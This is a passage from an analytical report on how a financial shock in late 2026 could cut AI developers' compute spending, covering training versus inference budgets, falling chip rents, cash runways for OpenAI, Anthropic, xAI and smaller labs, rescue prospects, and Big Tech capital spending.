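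Final training runs account for a small share of what developers spend on training compute. Denain and Wu put the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024. They put it at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If OpenAI's proportions were the same in 2025, final runs used about 5 percent of its compute, other development work 45 percent and inference 50 percent.

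Canceling final runs would therefore save very little, and it would leave a developer with nothing to sell from the experiments it had already paid for. A developer that needed large savings would have to cut experiments or inference, and cuts to experiments would be less visible. The next model could still come out on time, using ideas that researchers had already tested, and the loss would appear in later models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how developers allocate compute, which would reveal such a cut much earlier than a disappointing model would.

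### Would they protect training or customers?

Inference earns money now, while training only costs money until the next model is on sale. For 2025, Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and expenses of $9.7 billion, a loss of $5.2 billion. Without any training compute, the loss would have been about $1.1 billion. Without inference, Anthropic would have saved $2.7 billion but lost nearly all of its revenue. Almost any finance department under pressure from lenders or shareholders would therefore consider cutting training first.

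Strong demand would add to that pressure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Under those conditions, a developer that keeps chips for experiments has fewer for serving paying customers.

The argument against cutting training is that customers can leave. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. A developer that stops improving its AI can lose revenue and then have less to spend on compute. Anthropic's rise is evidence that developers' positions can change quickly. Its annualized revenue went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and overtook OpenAI's in 2026, after its coding agents became much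 more useful, though its way of counting cloud sales makes its revenue look higher.

A developer that paused would also have to compete with free alternatives. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. After a pause of that length, customers might get the same quality elsewhere for little more than the cost of running the chips. Even a developer that keeps improving its models faces pressure to lower prices. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

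The strength of this argument depends on how many developers the shock affects. If only one runs short of money, it would probably cut almost anything else before training, because cutting training means losing ground to all the others. If they all run short together, each can slow down without falling behind. You and Bye think revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving altogether, because many potential customers have yet to adopt existing ones. A shock to all developers could therefore slow training more than separate shocks to each would in total, unless a rival with plenty of cash keeps going.

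Developers could also save on experiments by copying others. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn which ideas work from the companies ahead of it, and so skip many failed experiments. Their evidence for this is weak, since MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai doesn't. If every frontier developer relied on copying at once, there would soon be fewer new ideas to copy.

### Where training and inference overlap

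Reinforcement learning makes the choice less stark. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same work chips do when serving customers. A developer can therefore move many of its chips between training and serving customers as demand changes, without buying a separate set for each.

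The type of shock then determines whether chips shift toward inference or training. If lenders withdraw but customers keep buying, as in the autumn of 2026, inference competes with training for a limited supply of chips. If customers leave, the chips that served them become available for reinforcement learning, as long as the developer can pay the rent. Training could therefore speed up for a few months, even in a shock that would eventually leave too little money for it.

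Developers can't switch every chip to research. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use some chips to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may be unable to reassign these. The largest training runs also need many thousands of closely linked chips, and a developer can't assemble that cluster from whichever chips happen to be idle.

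The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its compute grew only 2.6 times, Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If inference keeps getting more efficient, developers could serve more customers with a smaller share of their compute and also generate more attempts for reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit would go to developers that could still afford new hardware.

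### Would cheaper chips soften the blow?

A bust leaves a surplus of chips, and early signs of one had appeared by December 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to a summary by the Chinese news service 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Other reported declines were smaller. The head of the startup Featherless AI said new leases of three to five years cost 20 percent less than the October average, and hourly rents for Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chip fell 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24.

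Lower chip rents would offset part of a budget cut. If rents fall 30 to 40 percent, the same money rents 43 to 67 percent more chips, so a developer that had lost a third of its budget for new rentals could get about as much compute as before. Small developers would gain too. Kshirsagar argues that newcomers can't build on what a bust leaves behind, assuming that the chips on offer are old, but the chips getting cheaper in late 2026 were among the newest.

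SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices were still rising for the large clusters that developers use to train big models. He has chips to rent out, so he has a reason to say prices are rising, but a price difference is plausible because large clusters are harder to build and fewer companies own them. If the difference lasts, cheaper chips would help most with experiments, reinforcement learning and inference, and least with the largest training runs.

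It is also unclear how much of the fall in rents came from a shortage of money. 财联社 attributes the fall mainly to new US export controls, which left a temporary surplus of chips in the United States, and to higher financing costs and data center construction delays, which reduced AI companies' demand for chips. Of these, only the higher financing costs are the kind of pressure a financial shock would create.

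Some developers had rented more servers than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who described startups quietly trying to pass on servers. One of these startups had chips that sat idle between training runs. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, so it wasn't offloading them out of desperation.

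Anthropic also returned some rented chips, according to Parekh. That could be a sign of weaker demand, but it also fits Anthropic's stated plan to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that became available. The short-term compute had cost it significantly more than its multi-year deals in the third quarter and helped push it into an operating loss of $567 million.

Cheap rents reduce the income of the neoclouds and other companies that own the chips, which then order fewer new ones and find it harder to borrow. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before 2008, said that if the reports were accurate, the fall in prices had only begun. A long fall would keep existing chips busy and affordable through the first year of a bust, but leave less new compute for the second and third.

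Developers with long contracts at the old prices would benefit least from a fall in chip rents. Anthropic owes its minimum payments even if chips become cheaper elsewhere, so lower rents could help its smaller competitors more.

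## How long could each frontier developer last without new money?

Cheap chips only help a developer that can still pay for them. A company's runway is how long it can operate on the money it has before it must raise more or cut spending:

runway in months = (available cash + committed funding) ÷ monthly cash burn

Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in. Committed funding is money that investors or banks have agreed to provide but haven't yet paid, such as an unused credit line. A company that has $24 billion and burns $1 billion a month has a runway of 24 months.

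Purchase commitments shorten a runway by making spending harder to cut. Suppose a developer has $24 billion in cash, takes in $3 billion a month and spends $4 billion, mostly on rented compute. Its cash would last 24 months. If it then lost a third of its revenue, it could keep that runway by cutting $1 billion a month of compute. But if its contracts required it to pay for the compute whether or not it used it, it would burn $2 billion a month and run out of money in 12 months.

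Commitments also tend to grow as suppliers finish new data centers, so a runway estimate based on last quarter's cash burn can be too optimistic. Construction delays lengthen the runway. Anthropic pays its cloud suppliers only as they deliver, so if lenders stopped funding data centers, some of its bills would come due later, though it would also have less compute.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, according to people familiar with the matter (东方财富网, *OpenAI预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元 远高于年初预计的250亿美元*, 2026). It burned $8 billion in 2025 and $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (杨, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, 2026), but spending then rose quickly. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*,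 2026).

OpenAI will probably start 2027 with about $95 billion. This estimate assumes it burns $16 billion in the fourth quarter and includes the $11 billion that investors wired on November 6, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. If OpenAI then burns $40 billion a year, the money would last 29 months, until spring 2029.

That is too generous, because OpenAI expects to burn more in later years. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company projected a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 through 2030 in a July presentation. Subtracting $85 billion for 2026 and 2027 leaves an average of $64 billion a year for 2028 through 2030. At that rate, OpenAI would run out of money in late 2028.

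The forecasts also assume that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts this nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target and attributes much of the shortfall to a cool reception for its GPT-6.2 models. If annualized revenue started 2027 at $50 billion and rose steadily, it would have to reach about $160 billion by December for the year's total to be $105 billion.

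The table shows how long $95 billion would last at the 2027 burn rate if revenue fell short. In the middle column, spending stays at the planned level. The last column assumes that OpenAI saves 50 cents for every dollar of missing revenue, because serving fewer customers takes less inference compute.

| Revenue in 2027 | Runway, spending as planned | Runway, half the shortfall saved |
|---|---|---|
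| $105 billion | 29 months | 29 months |
| $75 billion | 16 months | 21 months |
| $50 billion | 12 months | 17 months |

The more compute OpenAI must pay for regardless of use, the closer it would be to the middle column. In practice it would act well before it ran out of cash, because suppliers who doubt a customer can pay tend to ask for payment in advance.

OpenAI also has some committed funding beyond its cash. IT Brief UK reported that it had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion when it closed a $122 billion funding round in the spring. Bank of America extended another $520 million in July, according to Reuters' *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026). Together, these would last about seven weeks at the 2027 burn rate.

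Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI's spring round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI plans to list in the first half of 2027. If a shock closed the market for new listings, OpenAI would lose the proceeds of its share sale and, unless it reached the milestone, the $35 billion from Amazon.

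OpenAI's latest private round has already been difficult. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and in early December it was still trying to raise the rest. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a lower valuation unless sentiment improved quickly, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

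A lower valuation alone wouldn't stop OpenAI from raising the money it needs. Raising $40 billion, enough to cover its expected cash burn in 2027, would dilute existing shareholders by about 3 percent at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and by a more painful 9 percent or so at $400 billion. The danger is that investors won't buy shares at any price OpenAI's owners would accept.

Borrowing is a weak alternative for now. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its debt expensive. Bankers have been pressing both OpenAI and Anthropic to get investment-grade ratings quickly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026).

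### How much compute has OpenAI promised to buy?

Published totals for OpenAI's compute plans range from $600 billion to $856 billion. The lowest is a target for compute spending through 2030 that OpenAI gave investors in February. The highest comes from the July presentation and covers "computing power and infrastructure" from 2026 through 2030. Stan notes that this broader category may explain part of the 43 percent difference.

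The totals in between are for agreements rather than plans. Deutscher cites a July report of more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts. OpenAI estimated earlier in the year that its compute agreements would cost about $750 billion through 2030, according to 杨. The simplest reading is that OpenAI has signed for roughly $665 billion to $750 billion and hopes to spend more.

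None of these totals can be used directly in the runway formula, which needs the payments due in the next year or two. OpenAI's projected burn for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even though its compute total had risen since February. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction. The July compute total exceeds the projected burn by $578 billion. Customers, or partners who carry the cost for a while, would have to cover that difference, as well as salaries and all other expenses.

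Companies such as Oracle borrow and build in OpenAI's place, and OpenAI owes them payments under its contracts. This makes OpenAI look less indebted than it is in practice. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June the company had no debt and had spent only $46 million on capital projects in a quarter.

### Anthropic

Anthropic stopped burning cash in the third quarter of 2026, so at that quarter's rate it could operate indefinitely without new money. It had a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion but an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, according to 财联社's *OpenAI“烧钱”猛如虎* (2026).

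Both figures can be right because an operating loss includes costs that don't use cash. Anthropic recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, Nolan reports, and it also pays staff partly in shares. Excluding both, it had an operating profit of about $2.6 billion, a margin of 15 percent. That is almost the same as its cash flow, so the other differences between profit and cash flow, such as capital spending and customers' early payments, seem to have roughly canceled out.

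Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rises, the shares it will owe noteholders become more valuable, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It listed on Nasdaq in November in the biggest initial share sale ever, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Figures for the amount raised range from $81.3 billion to nearly $120 billion, and the highest, from 虎嗅网, includes shares that Anthropic sold privately at the same time. Adding the lowest figure to the September total would give Anthropic about $228 billion.

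Anthropic's commitments are the main threat to that cushion. About $70 billion of the nearly $900 billion total falls due before September 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Annualized revenue grew from $71 billion to $81 billion during October, so Anthropic could now make those payments from sales, with a little left over for other costs.

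Suppose customers then cut their spending and Anthropic's revenue fell by half, to $40 billion a year. If it paid $70 billion a year on its commitments and about $20 billion on other costs, roughly its recent rate, it would burn $50 billion a year. At that pace, $228 billion would last four and a half years. But payments on the commitments will probably rise as new data centers open. If they doubled in the second year and stayed there, the money would last about two and a half years.

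Anthropic could therefore last longer after losing half its revenue than OpenAI could with flat revenue. Part of Anthropic's revenue lead comes from accounting, because it counts sales through cloud partners in full while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). This difference doesn't affect how much cash either company has. Anthropic also raised its money before any severe shock, while OpenAI still has to complete its listing.

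The positive cash flow may not last, because Anthropic's move to its own dedicated infrastructure would increase capital spending before it saved any money.

### xAI

Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, is part of SpaceX, so it has no separate runway. SpaceX raised $86 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Musk said in the autumn that it had closed another $40 billion in debt financing. If xAI burned cash as fast as OpenAI did in 2026, that $126 billion would last almost three years. But SpaceX also has to fund rockets and satellites from that money, and some of the new debt may have replaced older loans.

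SpaceX's other businesses could support xAI through a shock that hit only AI, but they also give Musk a reason to cut xAI's training, to protect those businesses. SpaceX already rents AI chips to other companies, and in December OpenAI agreed to supply its GPT-6 models to Musk's coding product, Grok Build (formerly Cursor). SpaceX could therefore keep earning money from AI even if xAI stopped trying to build the best models.

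### Smaller developers

Smaller developers are harder to assess because few of them publish their spending. The table lists one large funding round from 2025 for each of four companies. Any money raised since then would lengthen their runways.

| Company | Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and others | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
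| Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Mistral, a French developer of open-weight and commercial models | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion |
| Reflection AI, a US developer of open-weight models | October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion |

A company that burns $50 million a month could last more than three years on $2 billion, an amount that would last OpenAI 16 days at its 2026 rate of burn. A small developer can therefore survive a long shock if it keeps its research modest, but it can't match the compute of the largest developers while doing so. Its failure would reduce the number of AI companies but have little effect on the compute available for frontier training.

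Mistral has revenue from customers, which reduces the rate at which it uses up its cash, whereas Safe Superintelligence has chosen to do research before selling products. A fall in customer demand would therefore hurt Mistral sooner, but Safe Superintelligence would suffer more if investors refused to buy shares for a long time, because it has few other sources of money.

### Who might rescue a developer?

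The calculations so far leave out rescues. The largest developers owe their suppliers so much that a supplier might put in more money rather than let a customer fail, and several suppliers have already promised support.

Nvidia has made the largest guarantee. According to 虎嗅网, it guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio data center project that OpenAI is leasing, and it invested $30 billion in OpenAI. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described a possible backstop for a larger loan.

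A guarantee of this kind protects lenders. It helps OpenAI get compute on better terms while business is good, but it provides no cash to extend OpenAI's runway once the company is in trouble. It does give Nvidia a reason to keep OpenAI funded. If OpenAI stopped paying for the project, Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion, while $40 billion would cover OpenAI's expected cash burn for all of 2027. Nvidia's actual loss would depend on whether another company wanted the data center.

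Amazon has promised support to both of the leading independent developers. It has committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and it owns a stake in Anthropic and offers it a credit line. Microsoft has invested in at least four OpenAI rounds and has agreed to invest in Anthropic. Those sums are capped, and neither company has to cover a developer's losses. But as suppliers, Amazon and Microsoft together hold almost $550 billion of AI contracts, and they would lose future payments if a developer failed.

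Alphabet is in a different position because it competes, through Google DeepMind, with the developers it supplies. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a very large cloud customer but also a rival. Broadcom's backstop in the Apollo and Blackstone deal for Google's chips protects only the senior lenders, so it wouldn't rescue Anthropic.

A supplier has less reason to rescue a developer if it can easily find another customer. If OpenAI ran short of money while demand for AI stayed strong, Amazon and Microsoft could rent the chips it had been using to other companies, perhaps to Anthropic, and lose little. If demand fell across the industry, the chips might sit idle, and a rescue would be worth more to the suppliers. But they would also be losing AI revenue and would have less money to spare.

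### When would the backer need help too?

SoftBank is the clearest example of a backer that a shock could weaken. It put $30 billion into OpenAI's spring round, borrowing heavily to do so. In September about 20 banks committed to lend it $11.9 billion for two years, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). That loan falls due in September 2028, close to when OpenAI's forecasts imply OpenAI would run out of cash.

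SoftBank also sought a $10 billion loan secured on its stake in OpenAI. The talks stalled, and SoftBank reopened them in July by offering the banks a corporate guarantee, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*. The guarantee would require SoftBank to cover losses the banks could otherwise suffer if OpenAI's valuation collapsed, which is also when OpenAI would be most likely to ask SoftBank for help. SoftBank is also exposed to OpenAI through SB Energy, whose contracts are mostly with OpenAI.

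Oracle has to finish data centers for OpenAI before it can collect most of the money from their roughly $300 billion contract. On November 20, it announced that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill the contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). This reduces the risk that OpenAI's compute arrives late, but Oracle still depends on OpenAI to pay for it. By December 4, worries about OpenAI's finances had pushed the cost of insuring against an Oracle default to a record high.

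Nvidia has far more income than SoftBank or Oracle, but most of it comes from the same AI spending that supports its customers. A general fall in demand would therefore cut Nvidia's income and make it more likely to have to pay out on its guarantees. On November 25, S&P put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a possible downgrade. A $500 billion financing plan that Nvidia launched in August with six Wall Street firms had paid out nothing by November 19, which suggests Nvidia's backing can take a long time to turn into cash.

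Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have large businesses outside AI and would be the most dependable rescuers in a shock confined to lenders. They would still have to choose between supporting an independent developer and spending the money on their own models and data centers.

### Would a government step in?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance AI infrastructure. After criticism, she said that OpenAI wasn't seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed.

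Sacks's argument is strongest if one developer fails because of its own mistakes. It is weaker if a shock hits all developers at once, or if so few remain that the loss of one matters to the government. The government might also worry about damage outside the industry. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, estimated in May 2026 that eight technology companies deeply invested in AI made up between a third and 40 percent of the S&P 500's value.

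Scherer opposes a rescue. In an interview published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he distinguishes overt bailouts from covert ones, a distinction he credits to the law professor Cheryl Block. In an overt bailout, such as the one for US banks in 2008, the government provides cash, loans or guarantees. In a covert one, it relaxes its usual rules, for instance by letting a dominant company buy a struggling rival.

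Scherer's main example is the US airline industry, which got an overt bailout after the September 11 attacks in 2001. When that didn't restore lasting profits, regulators allowed a series of mergers. He blames the mergers for higher prices, worse service and fewer choices, and argues that they protected shareholders and executives at customers' expense.

Scherer also doubts that language models can automate much office work, a view that looks much weaker after Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. His objection to bailouts doesn't depend on that doubt, because investors can still put too much money into a useful technology, as they did with railroads in the 1870s.

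A bailout through a loan or guarantee could keep an independent developer in business for longer. If the government instead approved a takeover, the developer would survive only as part of a larger company, leaving one fewer independent developer. Approving a takeover is the easier choice politically because it would cost the government nothing up front.

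## Could the largest technology companies keep scaling through a shock?

The consolidation view assumes that the largest technology companies have enough money of their own to keep building when others can't raise any. Judging by their finances in the autumn of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could probably pay for about as much new capacity each year as they bought in 2026, but most of them couldn't pay for the much larger amounts they plan to buy in 2027 without outside money.

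The four spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The free cash flow figures in the table are from 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026).

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Planned for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
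| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion | −$26.1 billion |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its 2026 forecast in October. It cut the forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

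### How much of the cash drain is temporary?

Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) reports that Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and that the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. The $42.3 billion was what remained after Alphabet had paid a $5.2 billion European fine over Android and added $3.2 billion to its inventory. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been close to zero.

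The fine won't recur, but the spending on inventory might, because Alphabet has started selling its own AI chips to other companies and has to build them before it gets paid. Spending will also rise in the last three months of the year, when Alphabet has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion to meet its 2026 forecast. If operations bring in about $52 billion, as they did a year earlier, the shortfall will be between $11 billion and $21 billion.

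Meta's results included a $9.9 billion legal charge, mostly for a settlement with US states over harm to teenagers. Meta will pay the states over a decade, so the charge reduced its reported profit far more than its cash. Its small cash outflow came almost entirely from capital spending. Meta could face a bigger legal bill, because in October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta plans to appeal.

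Amazon's cash outflow is the largest and the least affected by one-off costs. Amazon (2026) reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September and attributed it mainly to investment in AI. If the quarterly figure of $33.5 billion is right, almost four-fifths of the year's outflow came in the last three months.

Microsoft's surplus, by contrast, was partly due to late deliveries from suppliers. It had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter, and if the deliveries had arrived on time, the surplus might have been nearer $14 billion. Microsoft also counts some long leases as capital spending, but these barely affect its free cash flow today because it pays for them over several years.

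### Why is negative free cash flow not insolvency?

A company is insolvent if it can't pay what it owes, but it can have negative free cash flow while making large profits. Alphabet had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, when it earned $26.2 billion. It deducts the full price of a server from free cash flow when it pays for it, but deducts the cost from profit over the six years it expects the server to last.

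Most of this spending is for growth. Depreciation, the accounting estimate of how much value existing equipment loses, was $8.4 billion at Alphabet in the third quarter, about a sixth of its capital spending. Alphabet could therefore cut its purchases by more than half and still replace equipment as it wears out. If chips last only one to three years, as Kshirsagar believes, replacement would cost more than the depreciation figure, but probably still much less than Alphabet spends now.

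The spending is also getting easier to stop. About 75 percent of Microsoft's capital spending now goes to short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Microsoft can cancel next year's chip order more easily than it can abandon a half-built data center. This flexibility protects Microsoft from insolvency, but it also means compute growth could slow soon after a shock.

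Long-term contracts make it harder to cut spending. Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, about five years of its recent operating cash flow, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. They cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and some run past 2031. Alphabet has also signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have yet to begin. In a shock, it would therefore have to keep buying some capacity, which supports the consolidation view. These commitments would keep Alphabet's compute growing through the first years of a bust, though they would make a long one painful.

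### How much could they build with no new money?

Operating cash flow, the money a business brings in after running costs but before capital spending, is a rough measure of whether these companies could keep scaling through a shock. The table compares each company's operating cash flow for the twelve months to September 2026 with the midpoint of its planned spending. A full year is a fairer basis than one quarter, particularly for Amazon, which makes many of its sales during the holidays.

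| Company | Operating cash flow | Planned 2026 capital spending | Share it could fund alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $168 billion | $220 billion | 76 percent |
| Alphabet | $180 billion | $200 billion | 90 percent |
| Meta | $133 billion | $140 billion | 95 percent |
| Microsoft | More than its spending | $170 billion | 100 percent |

Alphabet's figure is its free cash flow plus its capital spending. Meta's is the sum of its last four quarters, from Meta (2026) and 王. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow for the year at $62.4 billion, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Alphabet's and Meta's surpluses roughly cancel Amazon's outflow, so almost all of the total, about $60 billion, is Microsoft's.

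In 2026, the three companies with a shortfall, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, are about $79 billion short in total. The gap widens in 2027. If the four companies' spending rises 37 percent to $1 trillion and each company's share stays the same, these three will spend about $767 billion. If their operating cash flow grows by 20 percent, between Alphabet's recent growth of 13 percent and Amazon's of 29 percent, they would have $577 billion and would need to find another $190 billion.

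Without that $190 billion, the three companies could still spend slightly more than the $560 billion they plan for 2026. Microsoft's surplus would cover most of its own increase. A complete loss of outside money would therefore hold the three companies' spending roughly level instead of stopping it. If the whole industry kept its spending flat for a year instead of raising it by 37 percent, AI progress would fall about two and a half months behind, using the same method as the earlier delay estimates.

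These estimates leave nothing for dividends, acquisitions, maturing debt or Amazon's promised investments in OpenAI. But the companies could stop some payments to shareholders. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports $10.2 billion of dividends and share repurchases in one quarter. Alphabet has already stopped buying back its shares.

They also have savings. Meta had $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, nearly three times its share of the 2027 gap. But its long-term debt had grown from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in six months, according to Meta (2026), so much of that money is in effect borrowed.

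### How much more could they borrow?

Lenders gave no sign in the autumn of 2026 that they would soon stop lending to these companies. In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, raising more than four times its shortfall. In 2025, S&P's credit ratings for the four ranged from AA− for Meta to AAA, the highest rating, for Microsoft. Even Meta was seven steps above junk, while Oracle is now only one step above.

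S&P's negative outlook on Meta means it may downgrade the company's credit rating. Ma reports that S&P cited negative cash flow and uncertainty about Meta's spending plans. The direct cost of a downgrade would be small. If it added half a percentage point to the interest rate on $50 billion of new bonds, Meta would pay an extra $250 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of its 2026 capital spending.

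A bigger constraint is how much debt from a few borrowers the market can absorb. S&P projects negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for six large builders (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) and expects no recovery until 2029, according to 王. The forecast is presumably for the whole group, since Microsoft still has a surplus. Goldman Sachs expects debt to fund over a third of Big Tech's AI investment in 2027. If so, the largest companies would be competing for loans with each other and with the neoclouds, several years before their data centers start to pay for themselves.

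Some of the borrowing doesn't appear in the companies' own debt. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion in total, and it will start renting the buildings in 2028 and 2029. This spares it most of the construction cost now but commits it to years of rent. S&P has said it is watching such debt-like commitments.

Alphabet has gone further by providing $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, so it may have to pay if their tenants fail. These guarantees cost little cash in calm markets. In a shock that bankrupted neoclouds, Alphabet could owe money on buildings it doesn't own just as its own borrowing became more expensive, although it might also get to use the data centers.

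### Would shareholders force a cut?

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent on October 29, the day after it reported results, erasing about $500 billion of market value in the worst trading day in its history. Amazon's shares dropped about 7 percent in late trading after its results, while Microsoft's rose about 4 percent, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

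Shareholders seem to tolerate heavy spending as long as the older businesses that pay for it are growing. Meta had negative free cash flow, but its shares rose by more than 5 percent immediately after its results because its revenue was better than expected. Alphabet and Amazon are weak evidence that shareholders now punish any company that spends more cash than it makes, because both had other problems. Alphabet's search revenue had grown by 12 percent when analysts expected 15, and some investors feared that AI was taking users away from Google Search. Amazon had missed sales forecasts and gave a cautious outlook for the holidays.

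A lower share price makes raising money by selling shares only slightly more expensive for a company of Alphabet's size. The reported loss implies that Alphabet was still worth about $3.4 trillion after the fall. Selling $40 billion of new shares would have diluted existing owners by a little over 1 percent, or by a little over 2 percent if the price had halved.

Staff pay is a less obvious cost. Alphabet paid its employees $8.6 billion in shares in the third quarter. If its share price fell sharply, it would have to give them many more shares or more cash. Replacing all the share-based pay with cash would use a fifth of its operating cash flow.

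Meta depends most on shareholders for new money. Its $95 billion share sale, the largest in its history, is far bigger than its 2026 shortfall of about $7 billion, so most of the money must be for later years. Meta planned to raise $35 billion at once and the other $60 billion in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Meta plans to raise US$ 95 billion in shares for AI* (2026). A crash before then could prevent it from raising the $60 billion. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were considering taking part, in which case they would be helping to fund one of their biggest customers.

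The $60 billion would come from a new class of non-voting shares. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes, so he could sell more of the company without losing control. Shareholders who dislike his spending can sell their shares, but they can't outvote him. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, so shareholder pressure could work faster there, though neither company had given in to it by the end of October. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and told investors that Amazon could pay for its plan. Early 2027 will be a better test, because the companies usually set their annual spending at the start of the year.

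### How much do they depend on OpenAI and Anthropic?

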